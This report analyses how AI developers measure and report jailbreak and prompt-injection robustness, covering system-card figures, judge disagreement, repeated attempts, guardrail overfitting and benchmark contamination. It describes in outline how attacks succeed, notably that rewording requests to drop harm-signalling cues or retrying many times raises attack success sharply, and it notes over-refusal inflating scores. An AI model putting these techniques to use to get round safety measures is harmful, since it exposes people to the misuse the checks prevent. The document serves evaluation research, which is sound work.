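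In September 2026 OpenAI withdrew these tests because recent models had saturated them. It now uses tests built on GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had introduced only in July. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. It scored 99.99% on attacks in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI already describes that test as saturated. OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so training and testing again share a source. Attacks gathered by an outside company, Gray Swan, succeeded more often, with an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's per-attempt figure for hidden instructions would imply about 3% over the same number of attempts, if attempts were independent.

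### The 91.5% figure for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first published its main jailbreak figure for Astra two days before the release, in the blog post *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its "set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. The post does not describe the set.

OpenAI's system card reports results on a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts when instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but the widths of its confidence intervals are consistent with roughly 350 to 400 independent prompts in each category. For cyber attacks, the 95% interval runs from 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and from 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the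 difference.

The relation to training is only partly clear. Half of the prompts in each category came from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The implication is that the other half came from attackers that it had used. OpenAI published one combined score per category, which limits what the two halves can have been. If Astra refused every attack from the familiar half, it must have refused 83% of the held-out cyber attacks to average 91.5%. If GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of the familiar biology attacks, it can have refused at most twice its combined score on the held-out ones. The last two columns apply this reasoning to every category:

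| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol, all attacks | Astra, all attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol, held-out half, at most | Astra, held-out half, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 11.6% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 20.6% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 100% | 83.0% |

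Barring sampling error, Astra must have improved greatly in biology on attacks from an attacker it had not trained against. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not merely teach the model its own test prompts. In cybersecurity, the published figures do not establish any improvement on the held-out half. Results in the other categories make a decline there unlikely, but the combined score provides the least information about transfer in cybersecurity, the category OpenAI chose for its announcement.

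The way the test was built also favors Astra. OpenAI wrote that it expected low scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol because the attackers had aimed at earlier models. If two equally robust models each fail on 40% of attacks, independently of each other, a tester who keeps only the attacks that beat the older model will record 0% refusals for it and 60% for the newer one. OpenAI does not disclose whether it discarded unsuccessful attacks or which past models the attackers faced. This effect could account for part of the gap, but it would not by itself raise a model's score to 97%.

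Over-refusal could also raise the score, since the set contains only attacks. When OpenAI added two cheaper models to the card on September 22, it reported that GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber attacks and GPT-6 Sol 79.8%. It noted that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The effect looks small for Astra, which avoided over-refusal on harmless biology requests 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

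OpenAI supplemented the fixed set with its multi-turn test, using only held-out attackers that it described as "quite different" from those in training. Astra again did better than earlier models, and this result is more relevant to new attacks than the 91.5%. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks against Astra with its other safeguards in place. It found some that got help with developing software exploits, and it added mitigations. Four outside red-teaming organizations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore well supported as a comparison, but refusal rates on a fixed set can't measure how much effort a skilled attacker would need.

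### Comparing scores across cards

OpenAI gave reasons for some of its changes to the jailbreak tests and not for others:

| Model and date | Jailbreak tests | Published result | Stated reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | ChatGPT traffic; public jailbreaks on OpenAI's requests; human red-teamers; StrongREJECT | Chart only | Starting point |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Human red-teamers; StrongREJECT | 1 and 0.99; 0.97 and 0.96 | None |
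| GPT-5, August 2025 | Known jailbreaks on OpenAI's requests, under the name StrongREJECT | 0.995 to 0.999 for the reasoning model | None |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Multi-turn attackers | Chart only | More challenging, realistic scenarios |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Multi-turn attackers | Chart only | No change |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Multi-turn attackers; new fixed set of machine-written attacks | Chart; 91.5% to 98.3% on the fixed set | Fixed set added to test known jailbreaks |

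A near-perfect score such as GPT-5's could reflect better safeguards, an easy test or training on similar attacks. GPT-4o's high score suggests that the test was easy, as do results on the fixed set of September 2026. On that set, GPT-5.5 Thinking, a later model than GPT-5, refused 57.0% of the cyber attacks and only 11.5% of the high-risk biology attacks. These conditions are harsh because the attackers had targeted models of that generation, and OpenAI cautions that they do not represent real traffic. Even so, models from a line that resisted almost every known jailbreak in 2025 failed against most of the biology attacks written by an automated attacker. Training on similar attacks may also have contributed to the 2025 scores, since OpenAI does not explain in its description of that test how it relates to the training data.

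Replacing the test made differences between models visible again but made it harder to compare new models with older ones. When OpenAI retired its standard test of disallowed content, it published old and new results side by side for the same models, which let readers connect the two. It did not do this for jailbreaks. It ran the multi-turn test on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but published no StrongREJECT score for GPT-5.4. Readers can follow progress from GPT-5.1 onward but can't link it to the scores of o1, o3 or GPT-5.

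Scores can also stop being comparable even when a test keeps its name. In the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate in April and 1.000 in July. OpenAI had found that the April failures came from translation requests that broke no rule, and by July it had merged hate with harassment. But the July scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to their April scores for hate alone, which suggests that OpenAI copied the old numbers into the new row. If so, the row compares models on different tests. OpenAI warned in the July card that scores from outside its table were generally not comparable with those inside, but this problem would be within the table. In an August update, OpenAI explained that it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings its models use in deployment, because most usage happens there. Comparing those scores with scores from higher settings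 would therefore also be unfair.

OpenAI could have kept reporting 0.999 on known jailbreaks, but it adopted harder tests and disclosed the weakness of its prompt-injection scores, so it does not appear to be simply gaming the benchmarks. However, a harder test can also make a new model look better by making its predecessor look worse. OpenAI writes the attacks, trains the model, runs the judge and chooses which comparison to announce, and outsiders can't rerun the test without the prompts. Withholding the prompts keeps other companies, though not OpenAI, from training on them. OpenAI could resolve the main uncertainty about the cyber figure by publishing separate scores for the familiar and held-out halves, without releasing any attacks.

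## Choosing which jailbreak results to report

OpenAI has changed its jailbreak tests so often that its own models are hard to compare over time. Comparing models from different developers is harder still, because each developer decides what to attack, how many attempts to allow and which results to put in its summary. A developer could use this freedom to publish only flattering numbers, and its system card might look the same as if the developer had a good reason for every choice.

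### What Anthropic reports about jailbreaks

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which are the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request in those fields, a different Claude model answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A tester can therefore attack the model alone or the whole product, and a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

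Anthropic made claims about both in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. CyberScoop reported another claim about the earlier Fable 5.

| Model and date | What Anthropic tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Internal and external red-teaming | No known universal jailbreak |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Standard set of harmful and sensitive requests | Mixed, compared with Mythos 5 |
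| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Public product with its safeguards | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Standard set, single-turn | Slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Standard set, multi-turn | Better than Opus 5 on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Model acting as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in production | Lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared |
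| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Cyber safeguards | About as robust as Fable 5.1's; no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Safeguards | As robust as Fable 5.1's |

The results for Opus 5.5 depend on whether testers attack the model alone or with its production safeguards. Without the safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work, so a general willingness to help may be part of the reason. Yet Anthropic considers the model's cyber safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Both results can be correct, because a classifier can block a request that the model would have answered, so reporting only one would mislead readers.

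Some of these claims are about what testers did not find. A product can have no universal jailbreak and still have many that work on a few requests each. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic did not specify whether its testers had found partial jailbreaks of Fable 5. A statement that no critical-severity jailbreak exists depends on where the developer sets the threshold for "critical" and on how hard the testers searched. Such a statement is useful, and arguably closer to what matters than a percentage on an old list, but readers can't compare it with another company's percentage.

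Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as robust as before. Suppose the old classifiers blocked 100 requests, of which 10 were real attacks and 90 were false alarms. A version that blocks 45 might stop all 10 attacks and raise 35 false alarms, which would be a clear improvement, or it might stop only 4 attacks and raise 41 false alarms. Blocks fall by 55% either way, so that figure can't establish robustness, which has to be shown with attack tests.

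### Comparing one developer with another

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a cyber jailbreak set, while Anthropic announced that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Opus 5.5. A customer can't tell from these statements which product is harder to misuse. Earlier system cards had the same problem. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* points out that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts by an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. OpenAI's scores for GPT-5 gave the share of known jailbreaks that the model resisted. Adjusting for the number of attempts wouldn't make the figures comparable, because an attacker that learns from its failures is stronger than a list of old prompts.

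Outsiders can't settle the matter by running the tests themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the company's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic ahead of both on comparisons with competitors and on disclosing when test data had leaked into training. The analysis covers system cards in general, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreak tests.

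It is therefore easy to show that reporting is incomplete and mismatched, but this doesn't show that anyone hid a bad result. Companies have different usage policies, so one may allow a response that another counts as a failure. A company that serves its model through filters has reason to test them, but a company that releases its model's weights for anyone to run can't rely on filters. A model with strong hacking skills needs more cyber testing than one with weak skills. Some tests stop being informative or turn out to contain mistakes, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help people repeat it.

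Anthropic also publishes results that make its models look worse. It reported that Opus 5.5 had regressed on some multi-turn conversations and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 had become slightly less resistant to harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a conversation. But these regressions came from tests that Anthropic chose to report, so they don't show whether it left out unfavorable results from other tests.

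### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out conditions under which comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) makes sense. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. The threat model has three parts:

- a criterion for success, as an ideal expert would apply it
- a distribution of harmful aims, from which the benchmark's requests are a sample
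- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources, information and access

Two ASRs support a claim about relative safety if they meet two requirements. First, comparing the true values of the quantities they estimate must bear on the claim, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Second, each ASR must measure its quantity well, which they call measurement validity. Their example of failing the first requirement is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would make both survival rates more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

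The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 fail the first requirement, since the companies used different criteria and allowed the attackers different things. The comparison of 89% with 31% described earlier fails it too. The researchers behind that study ran their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat under 49 settings and drew eight responses at each, which gave 49 × 8 = 392 responses per request. They counted the method as successful if the most promising response passed. The rival method got one response, produced with the final prompt from a 500-step search. If every response had just a 1% chance of passing, independently of the others, the first procedure would succeed on

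1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

of requests and the second on 1%. The first method could thus win easily without being any better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even comparison, in which the rival method could also choose from 392 of the prompts produced during its search.

They then tested whether the 49 settings made any difference. They gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and drew 49 responses to each request at every setting. The share of single responses that counted as successful jailbreaks stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the output became more random. To see how this can happen, suppose one model always gives a harmful answer to two requests out of ten and never to the other eight, while a second model gives a harmful answer to each of the ten 20% of the time. With one response per request, both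 have an expected ASR of 20%. With 49 responses, the first model's ASR is still 20%, but the second's is almost 100%. A developer that publishes only the single-response figure omits the difference that matters most to an attacker who keeps trying.

The choice of requests can make a measurement invalid. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported an ASR above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests, a category OpenAI prohibited. When they checked the ten requests against the policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the policy plainly allowed. The high ASR is therefore weak evidence of a safety problem. Removing such requests from a developer's test would lower its published ASR and improve the measurement, so a change that makes the model look safer can still be justified.

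Validity can also fail because of the judge. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each failed half the time but scored 46% and 60%. Their figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real failures that the judge catches (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Share of safe responses that the judge wrongly flags (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Share of all responses that the judge classifies correctly | 80% | 80% |
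| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

A tester who knows the judge's error rates on each system can undo the distortion:

true rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50%, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%. The correction requires experts to label a sample of responses from each system. Applying one set of error rates to both systems would leave a false difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely measure a judge's accuracy separately for each model, although it can differ between models in practice. They cite an earlier study in which two kinds of judge often mistook a safe response style of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but seldom made this mistake with other models.

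### How far the judge and the attempts can move a result

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured the size of these effects in October 2026. They ran eight attacks on 50 requests from AdvBench against three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, and scored the responses with three judges. These were the keyword search, the classifier trained on human preferences and the language model with StrongREJECT's instructions mentioned earlier. The averages below come from the rates that Nguyen and colleagues published, with the lowest and highest of the eight attacks in brackets:

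| Model | Keyword search | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 44.8% (0–92%) | 14.8% (0–60%) | 10.0% (0–30%) |
| Qwen3 | 73.5% (2–100%) | 17.8% (0–58%) | 23.3% (0–50%) |
| Vicuna | 86.8% (40–100%) | 27.5% (0–80%) | 47.3% (6–100%) |

Testing eight attacks with three judges gives 24 attack success rates for each model. For Llama 2, eight of the 24 are exactly 0% and the highest is 92%. Someone could accurately quote one of the 0% rates to sell Llama 2 as safe, or the 92% rate to promote a new attack.

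The classifier and the language-model judge gave similar average success rates over all models, 20.0% and 26.8%, but nearly opposite results for some attacks. Attacks that translate the request had the highest success rate of the eight according to the classifier (62.7%) and the lowest according to the language-model judge (2.7%). Attacks that use persuasion had the highest success rate according to the language-model judge (52.7%) but only 6.7% according to the classifier. Correcting for how harsh or lenient each judge is overall would therefore not remove the disagreement.

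The ranking of the models was more stable. Vicuna had the highest average under every judge, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2. This is somewhat reassuring for customers who want to know which of several models is weakest, provided one tester runs the same attacks on all of them. Customers who compare system cards don't have such a common test. If a different judge scores each model, Llama 2 could have a higher average (44.8% with the keyword search) than Vicuna (27.5% with the classifier).

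Changing the number of attempts also reversed a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that places the request in a science-fiction story with one that repeatedly rephrases it. On Vicuna, the story attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while the rephrasing attack succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they allowed both attacks at most five responses per request, with a single search for the rephrasing attack, the story attack's ASR rose to 66% and the rephrasing attack's fell to 16%. They don't attribute the whole reversal to the number of responses, because the rephrasing attack also lost four of its five starting points.

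The judges also disagreed about how many of the 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 succeeded at least once in 100 tries. The figure was 100% according to the keyword search, 80% according to the classifier, and 50% according to the language-model judge. A researcher who read the responses without using formal criteria put it at roughly 42%. The keyword search had counted incoherent text as success because it contained no refusal. Even the lowest estimate is far above the first-try rate of zero, so the judges' disagreement doesn't explain away the effect of repetition.

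The sizes of these effects are weak evidence about commercial products. The largest of the three models has 8 billion parameters, none had the extra safeguards of a deployed service, and the sample was only 50 requests. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment once and claim no statistical significance. They did not validate the language-model judge for this use, and the same model helped produce two of the eight attacks, so it may have favored those two. They also did not fully specify how they selected responses for judging. The reversals show that such choices can decide a result, though they may do so less often with better judges and larger tests.

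### Attack authors and lenient judges

Researchers who propose a defense look more successful if they test it against weak attacks, while those who propose an attack benefit from a lenient judge. In 2024 Souly and colleagues observed that most jailbreak papers claimed high effectiveness, often close to 100%, and suspected that most of these claims were substantially exaggerated. They compared several automated judges, including one they had designed for their StrongREJECT benchmark, with human ratings of jailbreak responses. The existing judges rated jailbreaks as considerably more effective than people did, and the StrongREJECT judge agreed with people better than any other they tested. They had an interest in this result, but they also found a mechanism that explains it.

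Jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. In the bakery example, the assistant might reveal the secret recipe under attack but leave out the flour and double the salt. A judge that only checks for refusal would still record a success. Souly and colleagues called such results "empty jailbreaks". The translation attacks in the later experiment look like an extreme example.

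Keyword judges are sometimes stricter than language-model judges, however. Against Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues' keyword search counted persuasion as successful on 92% of requests and the language-model judge on 100%, possibly because some responses contained a phrase from the refusal list but still gave the requested help. An attack author who wanted the highest number would have had to try both judges and choose between them, which is a form of selection.

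Attack authors can also gain from extra attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on Llama 2 7B by repeating plain requests. They took the requests from a study that tested 17 jailbreak methods, the best of which had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts. Most of the others had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is uncertain. But many of the methods seem to have done no better than repeating plain requests, which their authors would have discovered if they had given the plain requests as many attempts as the attacks.

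Exaggeration by attack authors doesn't cancel out flattering choices by developers. If a paper overstates an attack's success, a developer may correctly report a low ASR for that attack while its model fails against another. A strict judge like StrongREJECT's can also make a model look safer if it complies but answers incompetently. A more capable successor with the same safeguards would fail much more often, which the earlier score wouldn't have indicated.

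### Evidence of selective reporting

*The Leaderboard Illusion* still provides the clearest documented case of testing many versions and publishing the best. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences rather than by safety. If all 27 were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would on average score about two standard errors above its true level. Meta may also have had an ordinary reason for the testing, since it makes sense for a company to try several versions of a product on the public before choosing one.

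No published study appears to document the same practice on a jailbreak leaderboard, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Meta's variants answered questions from the public on a site run by another organization, so outsiders could investigate them. A developer that runs a jailbreak test on 27 versions of a model internally leaves no evidence outside the company.

To establish that a developer selected favorable results, an investigator would need a list of every test the developer ran and a record of when it decided which to publish. Suppose a developer ran eight jailbreak tests before a release, and the new model did better than its predecessor on four and worse on four. If the system card reported only the four improvements, a random choice of four tests would have had a 1 in 70 chance of producing that set, because there are 70 ways to choose four tests out of eight.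 A reader who saw only the four published tests would have no reason to suspect selection.

An investigator who found a pattern like this would still need to check for innocent causes. Faulty tests tend to produce strange results, and developers investigate bad scores more eagerly than good ones, so a developer may find a real fault and drop the test for a sound reason. For example, OpenAI's low hate score for GPT-5.5 in April came from translation requests that broke no rule. Dropping faulty tests still biases the results if nobody looks for faults in the tests that the model passes. The investigator could check whether the developer kept equally faulty tests that the model passed.

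Outsiders can check a discontinued test when its material is public. StrongREJECT's requests and judge are available to anyone, so a researcher could run them, with known jailbreaks, on each model released since OpenAI stopped reporting the test. If the newer models did worse, that would greatly strengthen the suspicion of selective reporting. If they scored close to 100%, that would support OpenAI's explanation that it wanted a harder test. The researcher would be attacking the deployed product with all its filters, so the scores might not match those a developer got from the model alone. Jailbreaks that outsiders find are another partial check. For instance, thezvi linked to one by Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, but a single success doesn't show how often an attack works or whether the developer already knew about it.

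A developer can also report every result and still be selective about which ones it emphasizes. Simula's researchers concluded that Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported several safety regressions, including weaker resistance to prompt injection, quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They called this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence showed, and saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test data that had leaked into training. When a jailbreak test uses public prompts, readers need those details to judge whether a low attack success rate comes from a better safeguard or from training on the test prompts.

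## Experiments that compare public prompts with new ones

Outsiders rarely know whether a developer trained on a benchmark's prompts, but they can look for signs of it by running the same system on published prompts and on newly written ones. A system that has overfitted to the published prompts should do worse on the new ones. But as with the new ImageNet photographs, the new prompts may be harder, so a gap is only a possible sign of overfitting.

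### Ten guardrail models

In November 2025 Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, published a comparison of this kind in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. A guardrail model labels each prompt safe or unsafe, so that a service can block unsafe prompts before they reach the main model. Young tested ten of them on 1,300 public prompts and on 145 written for the study. The public prompts included requests from JailbreakBench, jailbreaks that people had shared online, and harmless conversations. The score is accuracy, the share of prompts that a model labels correctly, so higher is better. Young's table of gaps covers nine of the ten models:

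| Guardrail model | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points | Estimated gap on harmful prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 26 |
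| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 30 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 61 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell the most on the new ones. Young suggested that the model had overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly by training on them, and argued that buyers should judge guardrails mainly by how well they generalize.

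The last column, which is not from Young, corrects for the different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guardrail that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 32 points without any overfitting. If each model labels harmless prompts equally well in both sets, as the estimates assume, LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap almost disappears, because it catches only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Qwen3Guard's gap remains, because it catches about 91% of the harmful public prompts and 30% of the harmful new ones.

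Four of the nine estimated gaps are below 10 points and could be mostly chance, since the margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points. A small gap also isn't necessarily a good sign. The two models that did best on the new prompts, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts. A guardrail that flagged everything would score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one, so it would appear to generalize better than any model in the table.

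### Differences in difficulty and style

Five models still have gaps of 26 to 61 points on harmful prompts, and these gaps combine differences in difficulty and style with any effect of training. JailbreakBench's requests are openly harmful, while most of Young's new prompts place a request in a plausible professional context, such as research or corporate security. Averaged over the models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's categories and 97% on the new prompts with a business framing. Prompts that use a professional context are probably harder for any guardrail, whatever it was trained on.

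Young's public prompts provide some evidence of this. The guardrails mislabeled 57% of one collection of jailbreaks, shared online in 2022 and 2023, before JailbreakBench appeared. Developers could have trained on both collections, yet the error rates differ by at least 29 points. Fomin's experiment, which left one dataset at a time out of the training of attack classifiers, shows a similar difference between datasets that a classifier had *not* trained on. The classifier trained without AdvBench caught 91% of AdvBench's requests, but the one trained without HarmBench caught only 43% of HarmBench's.

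Some of the labels in the new set are also debatable. Young's published examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. Young counted an error whenever a guardrail let through a prompt from either category. The annotators agreed closely, but a guardrail may have been right to pass such prompts under the policy it was trained to enforce.

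Young acknowledges that the gaps could come from differences in prompt style rather than memorization. The study is good evidence that a high score on these public prompts doesn't predict a high score on professionally framed ones, but weak evidence that Alibaba or anyone else trained on a benchmark.

### Removing the words that signal harm

One way to reduce the confound is to keep the harmful aim of each public request and change how it is expressed. Golchin and Wetter (2026), of the data company Labelbox, did this with three public benchmarks in *Intent Laundering*. They argue that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of "triggering cues", words and phrases that openly signal harm. Some cues, such as "steal", are negative in any setting, while others, such as a request for detailed instructions on a dangerous subject, are suspicious only in context. They think real attackers rarely express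 themselves so plainly, though they support this by argument rather than with a sample of real misuse.

They also found that many AdvBench requests repeat one another. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. After removing near-duplicates at a stricter threshold, they kept 207 of the 520 requests. A clean AdvBench result therefore supports a weaker upper bound on the failure rate, about 1.4% with 207 independent requests instead of 0.57% with 520.

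Golchin and Wetter then rewrote the requests without the cues and tested ten models on each benchmark, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply on all three:

| Benchmark | Requests | ASR with original wording | ASR with cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

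These increases would not be meaningful if the rewriting had made the harmful requests harmless. To check this, Golchin and Wetter had a language model write down the harmful aim of each original request. A judge model then rated whether the response to the rewritten request served that aim and, separately, whether its details would be useful in practice. A rewritten request counted as a success only if the response was both unsafe and practical. On a sample of 100 responses, the judge agreed with the majority of three human experts in 90% of cases on safety and 94% on practicality.

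This check is fairly good but indirect. The experts rated the responses, not the rewritten requests, and GPT-5.1 did both the rewriting and the judging. If it misunderstood the aim of a request, it could have made the same mistake in both steps.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse benchmark requests largely because of the cues. This may well be true, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cues, because the rewriting also changed other things about the requests. It also can't show that the models had overfitted to these benchmarks, because any effective jailbreak raises the ASR from near zero to a high value, even on unpublished requests. A useful control would be to apply the same rewriting to unpublished requests. If the ASR on those also rose from about 4% to about 88%, the weakness would be general and not created by training on AdvBench.

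### Three explanations of a gap

A model may do better on public prompts because its training data contained those exact prompts. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and derivative datasets, so that even benchmarks with restricted access may reach training data indirectly. A model that has only memorized which prompts to refuse should start to fail when someone rephrases them.

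The developer may instead have trained on *similar* prompts, such as paraphrases or other prompts from the same source. Rephrasing the prompts or writing new ones of the same kind should then make little difference, but the model should fail more often on kinds of attack that were missing from its training. Fomin's results show this effect with one dataset of attempts to extract a password. The classifier's accuracy was 99.5% on the official test prompts when it had trained on other prompts from the dataset, and 79.4% on the dataset when it had trained on none of it.

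A model may also refuse a prompt because it contains wording typical of harmful requests, whether or not the model has encountered the benchmark. Such a model should fail to refuse harmful prompts that lack this wording and should refuse harmless prompts that contain it. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a suite of safety tests, includes two collections suited to checking the second prediction. The OverKill Test has 350 harmless questions built around harmful-sounding words, and the Over-Refusal Benchmark has 1,319 harmless prompts that a language model wrote to resemble toxic ones.

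The explanations make different predictions about how a model will behave compared with its results on the original benchmark:

| Test | Exact prompts in training | Similar prompts in training | Reliance on typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public requests rephrased, cues kept | More failures | Little change | Little change |
| New requests of the same kind, cues kept | More failures | Little change | Little change |
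| New kinds of attack, cues kept | More failures | More failures | Little change |
| Public requests with cues removed | More failures | More failures if training lacked such wording | More failures |
| Harmless prompts that contain cues | No unusual refusals | Some refusals possible | Many refusals |

All three explanations may hold for the same model. Golchin and Wetter's results fit the wording explanation best, because the models did just as badly on StrongREJECT as on the two benchmarks used to design the rewriting. But more failures after the cues are removed would be consistent with all three explanations, so this test alone can't distinguish between them. Young's experiment can't either, because the new prompts differed from the public ones in source, kind of attack and wording all at once.

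A developer can deal with memorization by keeping benchmark prompts out of the training data, but this will not help a model that relies on typical wording. Such a model needs training on harmful requests that look ordinary and harmless requests that look alarming.

### A rewritten mathematics benchmark

Researchers have run a more careful version of this experiment on mathematics. In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new set, GSM1k, built to find out whether models had overfitted to GSM8K. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, paid people to write the problems without help from any language model and kept the 1,205 finished problems private.

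Zhang and colleagues put most of their effort into making the new problems comparable to the old ones. The problem writers saw examples from GSM8K and had to match the number of steps in a solution. Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched as well. When people were asked to find the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

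Zhang and colleagues also tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before 2021. Neither model's accuracy differed much between the two sets. This is a weaker check than it sounds, because models that old are poor at arithmetic and their accuracy could not have dropped much.

Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 points lower than on the old ones. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, showed a gap at almost every size, while the most capable models of the time showed little or none. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, and Zhang and colleagues called this evidence of Goodhart's law. Even overfitted models had learned something useful, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

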